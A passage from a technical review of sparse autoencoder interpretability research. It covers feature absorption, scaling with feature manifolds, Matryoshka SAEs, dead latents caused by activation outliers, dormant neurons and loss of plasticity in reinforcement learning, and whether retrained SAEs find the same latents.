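The L1 penalty falls from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. Because it keeps falling as δ increases, SAE training can reach the absorbed solution by small steps. In the proof by Chanin and colleagues, the penalty falls from 2 to 1 because the merged latent's decoder vector can grow longer. TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but merging frees one of their *k* active latents to represent something else. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a variant of TopK.

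One test of the idea used artificial data with four features at right angles in 50 dimensions, and an SAE with exactly four latents. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer features occurred only together with the common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing on inputs that contained both. It therefore fired on 20% of inputs, although the feature was present on 25%. Neither superposition nor a wrong number of latents can explain this, because the 50 dimensions had room for all four features and the SAE had a latent for each.

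Dorrell shows more generally that if one latent fires only when another does, an optimal dictionary cannot contain both unless they have the same direction. Splitting and absorption both avoid this problem by making the latents mutually exclusive. In one GPT-2 SAE, all of the roughly 14 million pairs of latents that Dorrell checked satisfied this condition on optimal dictionaries.

### Absorption in language models

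In a Gemma Scope SAE of width 16,000, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that fires on most tokens starting with S but not on "short". A latent for variants of the word "short" fires on that token instead. Its decoder vector is only slightly aligned with the "starts with S" direction, but it fires about five times as strongly as the general latent would, so it adds a similar amount of that direction.

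They then asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of "short" and switched off one latent at a time. Switching off the "short" latent greatly weakened the correct answer, while no other latent had much effect. The effect vanished when they first removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent's decoder vector. So the model still used the information that "short" starts with S, even though the latent that seemed to represent this information did not activate.

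To measure how often this happens, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the first letter from the activations. The absorption rate is the share of tokens the probe classifies correctly on which no latent for that letter activates and a single other latent clearly supplies the information. Shi and colleagues found that the highest average rates in Gemma Scope were about 0.35, with more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues measured a rate of 0.49 in an SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

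These rates come from a single task, and other kinds of feature may behave differently. The measure also depends on thresholds that Chanin and colleagues chose by inspecting examples. They think it underestimates absorption because it misses cases where several latents share the information or the general latent fires weakly. It doesn't work in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B, where the letter information has already moved to another token.

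Narrow SAEs have a different problem, called hedging. An SAE with too few latents can reduce its reconstruction error by combining features that tend to occur together, so researchers can't avoid the problems of wide dictionaries just by using narrow ones. Shi and colleagues note that a combined latent is not always a mistake, because the model itself may represent correlated features together.

### Scaling laws and feature manifolds

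An SAE's reconstruction error falls smoothly as its width grows, roughly as a power law. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show that the same kind of curve can appear even if most of the extra latents represent no new features, so the curve alone doesn't establish that wider SAEs keep finding more of them.

In their model, feature *i* is present on a share $p_i$ of tokens and gets $n_i$ latents, which leave a loss of $L(n_i)$ whenever the feature is present. An SAE with *N* latents minimises

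$$\sum_i p_i\,L(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

If every feature is either present or absent, one latent is enough for each. The best SAE with *N* latents then covers the *N* most common features, and doubling its width doubles the number it finds.

A feature manifold is a feature that takes a range of values in more than one dimension. In GPT-2, for example, the days of the week lie roughly on a circle. Several latents can tile a circle, each covering a short arc. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added dozens of latents.

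For the mathematical version, they assume that frequencies fall with rank as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each feature falls as $L(n) = n^{-\beta}$. One more latent for feature *i* reduces the total loss by about $\beta\,p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$. At the best allocation, this gain is the same for every feature, because otherwise moving a latent would help. This gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

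If α is greater than β, then γ is greater than 1 and the sum of $i^{-\gamma}$ over all features is finite. Each feature's share of the latents therefore approaches a fixed value as the SAE gets wider, and the most common features keep large shares. The SAE finds a rare feature only once that feature's share amounts to about one latent, so the number of features found, *D*, grows more slowly than the width:

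$$D(N) \propto N^{1/\gamma} = N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

If α = 1 and β = 0.5, then γ is 4/3 and *D* grows as $N^{0.75}$. An SAE that is ten times as wide therefore finds $10^{0.75} \approx 5.6$ times as many features, which agrees with the formula in the paper. In a very wide SAE, the most common feature gets about 28% of the latents. If the cut-off is one latent, an SAE with 1 million latents finds about 12,400 features and one with 10 million finds about 69,000, so the average number of latents per feature rises from about 80 to about 145.

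If α is less than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to the width. The total loss follows a power law with exponent −min(α, β) whether α or β is smaller, so a smooth scaling curve can't show which case applies.

A single manifold could greatly reduce the number of features an SAE finds. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE with 100 million latents, where only the most common feature was a manifold and the loss on that feature fell very slowly as it took up more latents. The SAE found 3 million features, and the manifold used almost all the other latents.

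They don't settle whether real SAEs behave like this. To estimate α, they ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by activation frequency and found slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, which they read as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is −(1+α), so these slopes would make α negative, which their model doesn't allow. Splitting and absorption also change the frequencies of latents, so the slopes may be weak evidence about the frequencies of features.

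Michaud and colleagues' estimates of β depend on the shape of the manifold. For points on the surface of a sphere in six to eight dimensions, β was only about 0.05, and the SAE's loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. When the distance from the centre also varied, as it does if a feature can be strong or weak, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. They consider the second case more realistic. They also found that few latents in Gemma Scope had nearly identical neighbours, though extensive tiling should produce many.

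Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, provides evidence on the other side. Shi and colleagues report that Bhalla and colleagues tested five types of SAE on it and found that the latents for a manifold greatly outnumbered its dimensions. To represent calendar years, most of the SAEs used some latents for particular decades and others for the final digit. So tiling seems to occur in language models, but these results don't show that it accounts for most of a dictionary's latents.

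### Nested dictionaries

Absorption is partly a fault of the training objective, and changing the objective can reduce it. Bussmann and colleagues did this with Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls. The SAE has to reconstruct the activation several times, first with a small group of latents and then with larger groups that include it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2$$

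Here $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents only, and the full loss has a further term that helps prevent dead latents. In the main experiment, *m* took the values 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Suppose a punctuation latent is in the first group and a comma latent is in the last. If the punctuation latent stopped firing on commas, the reconstructions from the smaller groups would get worse, so the loss penalises absorption by later latents.

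On Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, a Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary SAE of the same width. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter on average, and the ordinary SAE needed three. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words. In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a general latent for female words that still fired on the name.

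The Matryoshka SAE was slightly less accurate, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. This tradeoff seems worthwhile for comparing populations of latents, since a general latent's activation frequency is more meaningful if the latent fires whenever it should. But a Matryoshka SAE still doesn't reveal how many features there are, because researchers choose the total width and the sizes of the groups. Shi and colleagues also point out that the method imposes a hierarchy in advance without showing that the model uses one.

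### Tests with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so researchers also test SAEs on artificial data whose features they know. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features are much more common than others, many form hierarchies, and about 34 are active at a time. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. They can't recover every feature, but each latent could in principle track one accurately.

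None of the five types of SAE did so. Each latent's F1 score measured how well its firing matched the presence of its closest feature. F1 combines false alarms and misses, and equals 1 for a perfect match. Matryoshka SAEs did best, averaging about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct answers reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so most of the information was available in the activations. The SAE type with the best reconstruction was poor at recovering features, which is a reason not to choose a dictionary by explained variance alone.

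*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports a much worse failure. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, and on average at most about eight were active at a time. Theory for two features predicts that the best dictionary merges a pair when one occurs only with the other, so Plascencia designed the experiment to find where SAEs switch from recovering features to merging them. The 200 SAEs trained under the main procedure showed no complete recovery and no merged pairs. Another 3,300 SAEs trained with a more common optimiser gave the same result.

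The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but most of their latents matched no feature. For a typical feature, the closest latent had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to 0.7. The share of latents active at once was 10 to 28 times too high. When the data had no hierarchies, SAEs with 256 latents used about 123 at a time to represent eight features. Doubling the training time in one setting made almost no difference.

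This is good evidence that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without recovering the true features, but it may not apply to most SAEs used on language models. Just 64 latents can span a 64-dimensional space, so an SAE that uses 123 at a time is hardly sparse. Plascencia also tested only plain L1 SAEs, on features with one fixed set of directions. The result is still a problem for theories that assume an optimal SAE, including those of Dorrell and of Michaud and colleagues, because training may not reach the optimum.

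Both sets of data have a definite number of features by construction, but the correct SAE width may still not stand out. In Plascencia's experiment, SAEs with 512 latents matched more of the 256 features than SAEs with exactly 256 did. So the failure of SAEs to settle on a number of features in language models doesn't show that those models lack one.

### Whether splitting carries information about training

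Splitting could still reveal something about training if a model makes finer distinctions in subjects that were common in its training data. A model trained on a lot of chemistry might represent many kinds of reaction differently, which would give an SAE more ways to divide a general chemistry latent. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, when β = 0.5, a manifold that occurs ten times as often gets about 4.6 times as many latents to tile it. They also cite Templeton and colleagues' finding that SAEs learn latents for concepts roughly in order of how common the concepts are.

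However, the frequencies in this model are those in the text used to train the SAE. Researchers often choose text similar to the language model's training data, which makes the effects of the two datasets hard to separate. An SAE trained on chemistry papers might divide chemistry finely even if the language model had seen little of it. In Dorrell's results, the GPT-2 SAE that satisfied the optimality condition on its own kind of text violated it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, which shows how closely a dictionary fits the text it was trained on.

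A split between commas and periods is weak evidence of learning, because these tokens enter the network as different vectors even before training. A split between two uses of the same word would be stronger evidence, since the network has to use context to tell them apart. New latents may also be more useful to count than refined ones, because they add information that the narrower SAE lacked.

A direct test would keep the SAE's training text, width and L0 the same and change only the language model's training data. For example, researchers could train two models on different amounts of chemistry and count the chemistry latents in each at several SAE widths. If the model trained on more chemistry consistently had more of these latents, the counts would be evidence about its training even if the model had no definite number of features. None of the experiments described above makes this comparison.

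## Dead features in the dictionary and dormant neurons in the model

Dead latents are part of the SAE, while dormant neurons are part of the model. The two are easy to confuse because researchers detect both by looking for missing activity and repair both by giving the unit new weights. A researcher can get rid of dead latents by retraining the SAE, without changing the model. Dormant neurons are there whether or not anyone trains an SAE, and they may mean that the model is losing its ability to learn.

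### Remedies for dead latents

Dead latents were a serious obstacle to building large dictionaries. In the widest dictionary by Templeton and colleagues, only 12 million of 34 million latents worked. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, but only 7% were dead in their 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4, which used two. The 90% comes from SAEs with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small, so the difference between the figures doesn't measure how well the countermeasures work. But on GPT-2 small, either countermeasure made the number of dead latents fall during training, after an early spike.

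A dead latent tends to stay dead because SAE training adjusts weights using the gradient, which is how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight. If a latent is zero on every token, a small change to its encoder weights leaves it at zero, so the loss doesn't change. The gradient for those weights is therefore zero, and training doesn't update them.

One countermeasure to dead latents is transposed initialisation, in which the encoder matrix starts as the transpose of the decoder matrix. Each latent then begins by detecting the same direction it adds to the reconstruction. If the two directions were random and unrelated, a latent would fire on one pattern and add another. This would usually make the reconstruction worse, so training would probably push the latent's activity towards zero.

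The other countermeasure is an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which gives dead latents something to learn from. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. AuxK takes the dead latents with the largest values before the TopK step (typically 512 of them) and uses them to make a reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of this error. The full loss is

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

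where α is typically 1/32. Dead latents thus learn to represent whatever the working latents leave out. AuxK adds only about 10% to the computing cost. An older method, resampling, periodically gives dead latents new weights that point towards inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. The SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained with resampling for comparison also had few dead latents.

### Activation outliers

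All these methods assume that latents die because something goes wrong in SAE training. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in some models, most latents are dead before training starts. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained TopK SAEs with the same settings on models of language, images, proteins and DNA. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Within ESM3, a protein model, the dead share ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

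The cause is dimension-level activation outliers, which are entries in the list of activations that have a large value on every token and vary little around it. Suppose one entry is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A latent whose encoder weight for the large entry starts at +0.01 gets a contribution of +10 from it on every token, which outweighs everything else, so the latent always fires. If the weight starts at −0.01, the contribution is −10 and the latent never fires. Only latents whose weight for that entry is very close to zero respond to the content of the text.

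In general, let μ be the mean activation and *w* a latent's encoder weights. At the start of SAE training, when the SAE's learned offsets are zero, the latent's value before the ReLU is

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first term is the same for every token, and the second depends on the token. To compare their sizes, Simon and colleagues define

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

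where σ lists the standard deviation of each entry. A large γ means that the constant term dominates, so a latent's random starting weights decide its fate.

They derive the share of dead latents from γ alone. For random weights of length 1 in *d* dimensions, the constant term varies between latents with a standard deviation of about $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. For a typical latent, the other term varies between tokens with a standard deviation of about $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, the largest upward fluctuation is about *C* = 4.26 standard deviations. A latent is dead if its constant term is so negative that even this fluctuation can't bring it above zero. The share of such latents is

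$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The number of dimensions cancels out, so one formula applies to models of different sizes.

In a TopK SAE, a latent must also rank among the *k* largest on at least one token. If γ is large, the same few latents rank highest on almost every token, and the rest are dead even if their values are positive. The total share of dead latents is then about

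$$P(\text{dead in a TopK SAE}) \approx \Phi\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

with $t_k = 2.42$ for 8,192 latents and *k* = 64. This approximation is good for γ above about 3. The formulas give these shares at the start of SAE training:

| γ | Dead by ReLU | Dead in a TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% |

AlphaFold3 has a γ of about 15, and 98% of its latents were indeed dead at the start. GPT-2 has a γ below 1, and the ReLU formula gives almost no dead latents at that value. The formulas are less accurate when activations sometimes take extreme values, because a rare large fluctuation can activate a latent that should be dead. ESM3's middle layer has a γ of about 8, for which the TopK formula gives 97% dead latents. Only 83% were dead at the start, probably because of such fluctuations.

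Simon and colleagues compared γ with the share of dead latents in 454 combinations of model and layer. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities give the same ordering, was 0.82 for latents dead because of ReLU and 0.89 for latents dead because of the TopK step. The SAEs were untrained, so these correlations don't measure how well γ predicts the share of dead latents after training. The result depends on scaling every token's activation to the same length before computing γ. Without this step, the correlation across the layers of one large vision model was −0.61.

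There is also good evidence that the outliers cause latents to die. Raising γ in artificial data always increased the share of dead latents. Removing the mean from AlphaFold3's activations reduced the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5%.

### How dead latents revive

Some of these latents start to fire during SAE training. Latents with positive values that never rank among the *k* largest recover fairly quickly. The active latents first learn to reconstruct the mean, and then their activity falls, which lets others into the top *k*. In artificial data with a γ of 20, this took about 200,000 training steps.

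Latents with negative values on every token recover much more slowly. They get no gradient, so they can revive only if the SAE changes $b_{pre}$, the learned offset that it subtracts from every activation. With $b_{pre}$ held fixed, they never recovered. The constant term disappears once $b_{pre}$ is close to the mean, but training changes $b_{pre}$ slowly. When γ was 5 or less, $b_{pre}$ reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps. When γ was 30 or more, it reached only 50–70% after 2 million steps, and 75–90% of latents were still dead at that point. In three real models, including AlphaFold3, $b_{pre}$ had moved less than 0.3% of the way to the mean after 100,000 steps.

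This explains why AuxK works on some models but not others. AuxK applies the ReLU before it reconstructs the error, so a latent with a negative value still gets no gradient. It mainly stops latents that are slightly above zero from falling below it while the others reduce their activity. At high γ, most dead latents were below zero from the start, so AuxK helps little.

A simpler solution is to set $b_{pre}$ to the mean (or a type of median) before training the SAE, which takes almost no extra computation. This also produced better dictionaries. On ESM3, an SAE with 2,048 latents and this starting point had latents for 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an ordinary SAE with 8,192 latents had them for 73. Centring the activations this way was not enough for Evo1, a DNA model, where 58% of latents were still dead after training. In Evo1, 4 of 4,096 directions account for 99% of the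 variation in activations, so only latents aligned with those directions reach the top *k*. Rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in every direction removed the remaining dead latents.

### What the dead share reveals about a model

Outliers explain why the dead share differs between models when the SAE stays the same, but not why it usually rises with width. All three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries used activations from the same layer, so they had the same γ, yet the dead share rose from 2% to 65%. The difference was even larger for GPT-2 small, where Simon and colleagues had almost no dead latents at a width of 8,192, while Gao and colleagues had up to 90% at 2 million on a nearby layer. Gao and colleagues already initialized $b_{pre}$ to a median of the activations, so outliers probably weren't responsible. The dead share for a single model can therefore vary widely with the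 SAE's width and training method.

For the same reason, the number of working latents isn't an estimate of how many features a model has. Templeton and colleagues expected that a better training procedure might leave fewer dead latents.

If the SAE's width and training method are fixed and the activations are uncentred, a high dead share probably means that the model's activations have a large constant part or vary in only a few directions. These properties come from the model's architecture and training, but Simon and colleagues leave open why outliers are so much larger in some models than in others. Until someone explains this, a high dead share is not evidence of any particular training fault. Researchers can also detect outliers with less compute by calculating γ from a sample of activations, without training an SAE.

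The share of dead latents could easily mislead a researcher who compares checkpoints without centring the activations. If γ rose from 2 to 5 during a model's training, the share of latents dead by ReLU at the start of SAE training would rise from about 2% to 20%. The researcher might conclude that the model had lost features, when only the mean had grown relative to the variation around it.

### Dormant neurons and loss of plasticity

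The main evidence on dormant neurons comes from reinforcement learning, in which a network (the agent) learns from rewards for its actions. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, score each neuron by its average activity relative to its layer. If $h_i(x)$ is the activity of neuron *i* on input *x*, and the layer has *H* neurons, the score is

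$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_k(x)|}$$

A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. Suppose a layer has four neurons with average activities of 4, 3, 0.9 and 0.1. Dividing each by the layer's average of 2 gives scores of 2, 1.5, 0.45 and 0.05. The last neuron is dormant at τ = 0.1, a value that Sokar and colleagues often use, but not at τ = 0.025, which they use in one experiment. Because the scores are relative to the layer's average, they wouldn't change if the activity of all four neurons fell to a hundredth of its former level.

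Researchers study dormancy because of its link to loss of plasticity, the gradual decline in a network's ability to learn new things. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that agents that cycle through a sequence of Atari games lose the ability to learn good strategies. Loss of plasticity differs from forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill but may still be able to learn a new one.

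Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant neurons rises steadily while DQN, a standard agent, learns to play Atari games. DQN learns to predict the future rewards of each action, and its training targets change as it learns because it computes them partly from its own earlier predictions. To test whether changing targets matter, the researchers trained an image classifier on a fixed set of images. The number of dormant neurons fell when the correct labels stayed the same, but jumped each time they shuffled the labels. They also trained agents on a fixed collection of recorded play. Dormancy rose with the usual changing targets and fell with fixed random ones. Changing targets therefore seem to be a more important cause than changing inputs.

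Neurons that became dormant mostly stayed that way, and removing them during training didn't affect the agent's performance. This suggests that they contributed nothing at the time, but their dormancy could still be harmful, because the network might have needed them later. To test this, Sokar and colleagues took an agent with many dormant neurons and trained it to imitate a better one. A newly initialised network improved steadily at the same task, while the old network got worse and gained more dormant neurons. The old network also differed from the new one in other ways, such as the size of its weights, so the experiment shows that dormancy accompanies loss of plasticity, but not that it causes it.

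### Resetting neurons as a causal test

Resetting the dormant neurons is a more direct test. Sokar and colleagues' method, ReDo, checks for them at regular intervals, gives each one new random incoming weights, and sets its outgoing weights to zero. Resetting a completely silent neuron this way leaves the network's output unchanged but lets the neuron learn again.

ReDo greatly reduced dormancy and improved performance across 17 Atari games. It helped most when the agent made more training updates per step of play. Extra updates normally produce more dormant neurons and eventually make performance collapse, but with ReDo the agent benefited from the extra updates. ReDo also did better than adding a penalty on large weights or periodically resetting one of the network's last layers.

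Resetting the same number of neurons at random, or those with the highest scores, made performance collapse. These controls show that the score identifies neurons the network can do without. They are weaker evidence that dormancy causes loss of plasticity, because resetting working neurons should hurt performance whatever the cause of that loss. Resetting also adds new random weights during training, which might help even a network with no dormant neurons.

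*Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence against this last possibility. The researchers trained large networks to control simulated bodies, such as a humanoid and a dog. In an ordinary large network, dormancy rose in the part that estimates future rewards, and the gradients shrank. Neither happened as much in a large network from which they had randomly removed some weights before training. Resets substantially improved the ordinary network but didn't help the sparse one, and may have harmed it slightly. So fresh weights don't help every network. However, the sparse network also had smaller weights and less conflict between gradients from different examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dormancy.

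### Gradients and firing rates

The dormancy score measures how active a neuron is, which may not be a good guide to whether it can still learn. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, propose replacing activity in the score with gradient size. In a simple ReLU network, a silent neuron also gets no gradient, and resetting neurons by either score works about equally well.

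The two scores disagree more often in newer designs. Some activation functions let a neuron keep learning when its output is close to zero. Normalisation layers rescale the activity of a whole layer, so a neuron's output depends partly on the other neurons. When a network adds several branches together, the sum doesn't show how much each branch contributed. In a network with both summed branches and normalisation, ReDo left many neurons with small gradients untouched and reset many with large ones. It also failed to restore the agent's ability to learn.

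*Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He and Liu, 2025) proposes resetting a neuron only if its output and its gradient are both zero. The paper tests this on an agent that chooses the quality of streamed video to suit the available bandwidth. Resetting improved the paper's measure of viewing quality by 178% when the bandwidth alternated between high and low, but by only 1.6% on recorded bandwidth without such switches. This fits the finding that plasticity matters most when the task keeps changing.

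A neuron can also be active and receive a gradient but hardly change, because its weights are very large. *Stagnant Neuron* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls a neuron stagnant if the ratio of its gradient to its incoming weights is less than a quarter of the layer's average. Suppose two neurons both have a gradient of length 0.02, but one has incoming weights of length 1 and the other of length 20. Their ratios are 0.02 and 0.001. If the layer's average ratio is 0.01, only the neuron with the larger weights is stagnant, although a score based on the gradient alone would be the same for both.

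In one study, teams of agents learned five tasks in turn and then went back to the first. Their error on that task settled at a higher level than it had the first time. By then the average gradient was close to zero and the weights had grown. The shares of stagnant, dormant and low-gradient neurons followed different curves during training, so the three measures aren't interchangeable. The researchers also made neurons stagnant artificially by altering their gradients without changing their outputs, and the error rose with the number of stagnant neurons. That result is almost guaranteed, since a neuron that barely updates can barely learn, and it doesn't show how much of the natural loss of plasticity comes from stagnant neurons.

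The dormancy score also overlooks neurons that are active all the time. A ReLU neuron that is above zero on every input just passes on a weighted sum of its inputs, so it adds nothing that a linear layer couldn't do. Its dormancy score can be high even though it no longer distinguishes one kind of input from another. Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026), in *Load Balancing Neurons*, therefore measure each neuron's firing rate ρ, the share of inputs on which it is active. The information in its on/off state is

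$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

This is 1 bit at a firing rate of 50% but only about 0.08 bits at 1% or 99%.

Robine and colleagues trained a network on a long sequence of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of image apart. The tasks were about equally hard on average, so falling accuracy indicates loss of plasticity. In ordinary training, most firing rates fell towards zero as accuracy dropped. ReDo, one of the remedies tested, removed most of the nearly silent neurons, but many neurons then fired on 75–95% of inputs, and accuracy was lower than with the other remedies. Counting only dormant neurons would have made ReDo look like an almost complete solution. In another experiment, where the network had to recognise a growing number of image classes, ReDo left most neurons inactive and did worse than no remedy.

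Robine and colleagues also controlled firing rates directly, by adjusting each neuron's threshold to keep its rate within a target range. This performed at least as well as the reset-based methods in both experiments, without erasing what a neuron had learned. It is also better evidence than a correlation that firing rates affect performance. But there seems to be no single healthy distribution of firing rates. In the experiment with growing classes, one successful method kept most neurons at 10–30% and another kept them around 50%. In the experiment with pairs of images, some methods greatly improved accuracy even though many neurons stayed near zero.

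No single measure of plasticity is generally accepted. *Plasticine* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a software package for comparing remedies for loss of plasticity, includes the share of dormant neurons as one of six measures, alongside the size of the gradients and the number of directions that the activations use. The paper calls the accurate measurement of plasticity an open question.

### Dead latents and dormant neurons as diagnostic signs

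Despite these problems, dormancy is a better sign of a training fault than the share of dead latents in an SAE. Researchers have linked dormancy to changing targets during training and to worse learning, and repairing dormant neurons has often improved the model. Repairing dead latents improves only the dictionary, so the 72% of latents that were dead in an SAE trained on AlphaFold3 are not evidence that AlphaFold3's own training went badly.

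Widening also affects dead features and dormant neurons differently. The share of dead features rose sharply in the wider Claude dictionaries, whereas Sokar and colleagues found a similar percentage of dormant neurons when they doubled and quadrupled the width of DQN's layers. Comparing dormancy between models of different sizes is therefore less likely to mislead than comparing dead shares between SAEs of different widths, although the result still depends on the dormancy threshold τ.

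Dead SAE latents and dormant model neurons can each occur without the other. A dormant MLP neuron adds almost nothing to the residual stream, so an SAE trained on that stream has almost nothing from the neuron to reconstruct, and all of its latents could be active even if the model has many dormant neurons. Large outliers could also leave most of an SAE's latents dead when all of the model's neurons are active.

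A neuron's firing rate is the same statistic as a latent's activation frequency, but low values in the two histograms mean different things. SAE training is designed to make latents fire rarely, so an average frequency of 0.4% is normal for a dictionary. In a layer of ReLU neurons, a typical firing rate of 0.4% would suggest that the layer had almost collapsed.

Dormancy is also a more practical warning sign, because researchers can measure it on a small batch of inputs while the model is training. To track the share of dead features, they would have to train a new SAE at every checkpoint. But the experiments on dormancy used game-playing agents, simulated bodies, video streaming and image classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about language models. In pre-training, the correct next token for a given passage doesn't change, and Sokar and colleagues found that dormancy fell when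 targets were fixed. Dormancy may therefore be a greater risk when developers later train a language model with reinforcement learning, particularly if the tasks change during training.

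## Whether repeated runs find the same features

When researchers retrain an SAE on the same activations with a new seed, the latents come out in a different order and many point in new directions. To count the latents that recur, they first have to decide which latents in the two dictionaries correspond.

### Ways to match latents

Maximum-cosine matching pairs each latent with the most similar latent in the other run, even if several latents share that match. Hungarian matching pairs latents one to one so that their total similarity is as high as possible. Mutual-nearest-neighbour matching keeps a pair only if each latent is the other's closest match. With any of these methods, researchers then count the pairs whose similarity reaches a threshold, usually 0.7.

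The table gives invented cosine similarities between latents A, B and C in one SAE and X, Y and Z in another.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Maximum-cosine matching finds a match for all three latents, because A and B can both match X. Mutual-nearest-neighbour matching finds two matches, A–X and C–Z. Hungarian matching finds B–X and C–Z. It pairs A with Y and B with X because their total similarity, 0.65 + 0.72, is higher than the 0.75 + 0.10 from pairing A with X and B with Y, but the A–Y similarity is below the threshold. If the threshold rises to 0.74, maximum-cosine and mutual-nearest-neighbour matching each find two matches, and Hungarian matching finds one.

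The choice between Hungarian and maximum-cosine matching has made little difference. Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same share of matched latents with both, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Extra conditions for counting a match matter much more. Paulo and Belrose run Hungarian matching twice, on the encoder weights and on the decoder weights, and count a latent as shared only if both runs choose the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. The two matchings chose the same partner for 67% of latents, but only 2% also passed the threshold, so the same dictionaries could be described as mostly alike or almost entirely different depending on whether the threshold is applied.

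### Shared latents in Pythia and Llama

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with about 33,000 latents, on an MLP in Pythia-160M and found that the SAEs shared 42% of their latents. The 30% figure mentioned earlier, for an MLP in Llama 3 8B, comes from SAEs with about 131,000 latents. Each latent in the Pythia SAEs either had a close counterpart in the other SAE or had nothing much like it there.

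Training more SAEs reduced the number of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in another SAE was almost unrelated to it. A single SAE therefore probably misses patterns that a person would recognise and another run would find.

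The share also depends on the SAE's settings. It fell with width and when Paulo and Belrose allowed more active latents per token, and it rose when they trained for longer. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. This helps explain why Leask and colleagues found 94% agreement between two small GPT-2 SAEs trained with an L1 penalty.

Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Two Gemma Scope SAEs may therefore have similar latents partly because they shared a seed.

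### Reappearance across 96 SAEs

With only two SAEs, a researcher can't tell whether an unmatched latent recurs half the time or never. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the seed. For latent *i* in one of them, they estimated the reappearance probability as the share of the other *N* = 95 SAEs that contain a match:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(e_i,\,e_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big]$$

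A latent counts as stable if its fraction of matches is at least 0.95 (91 or more of the 95) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (four or fewer).

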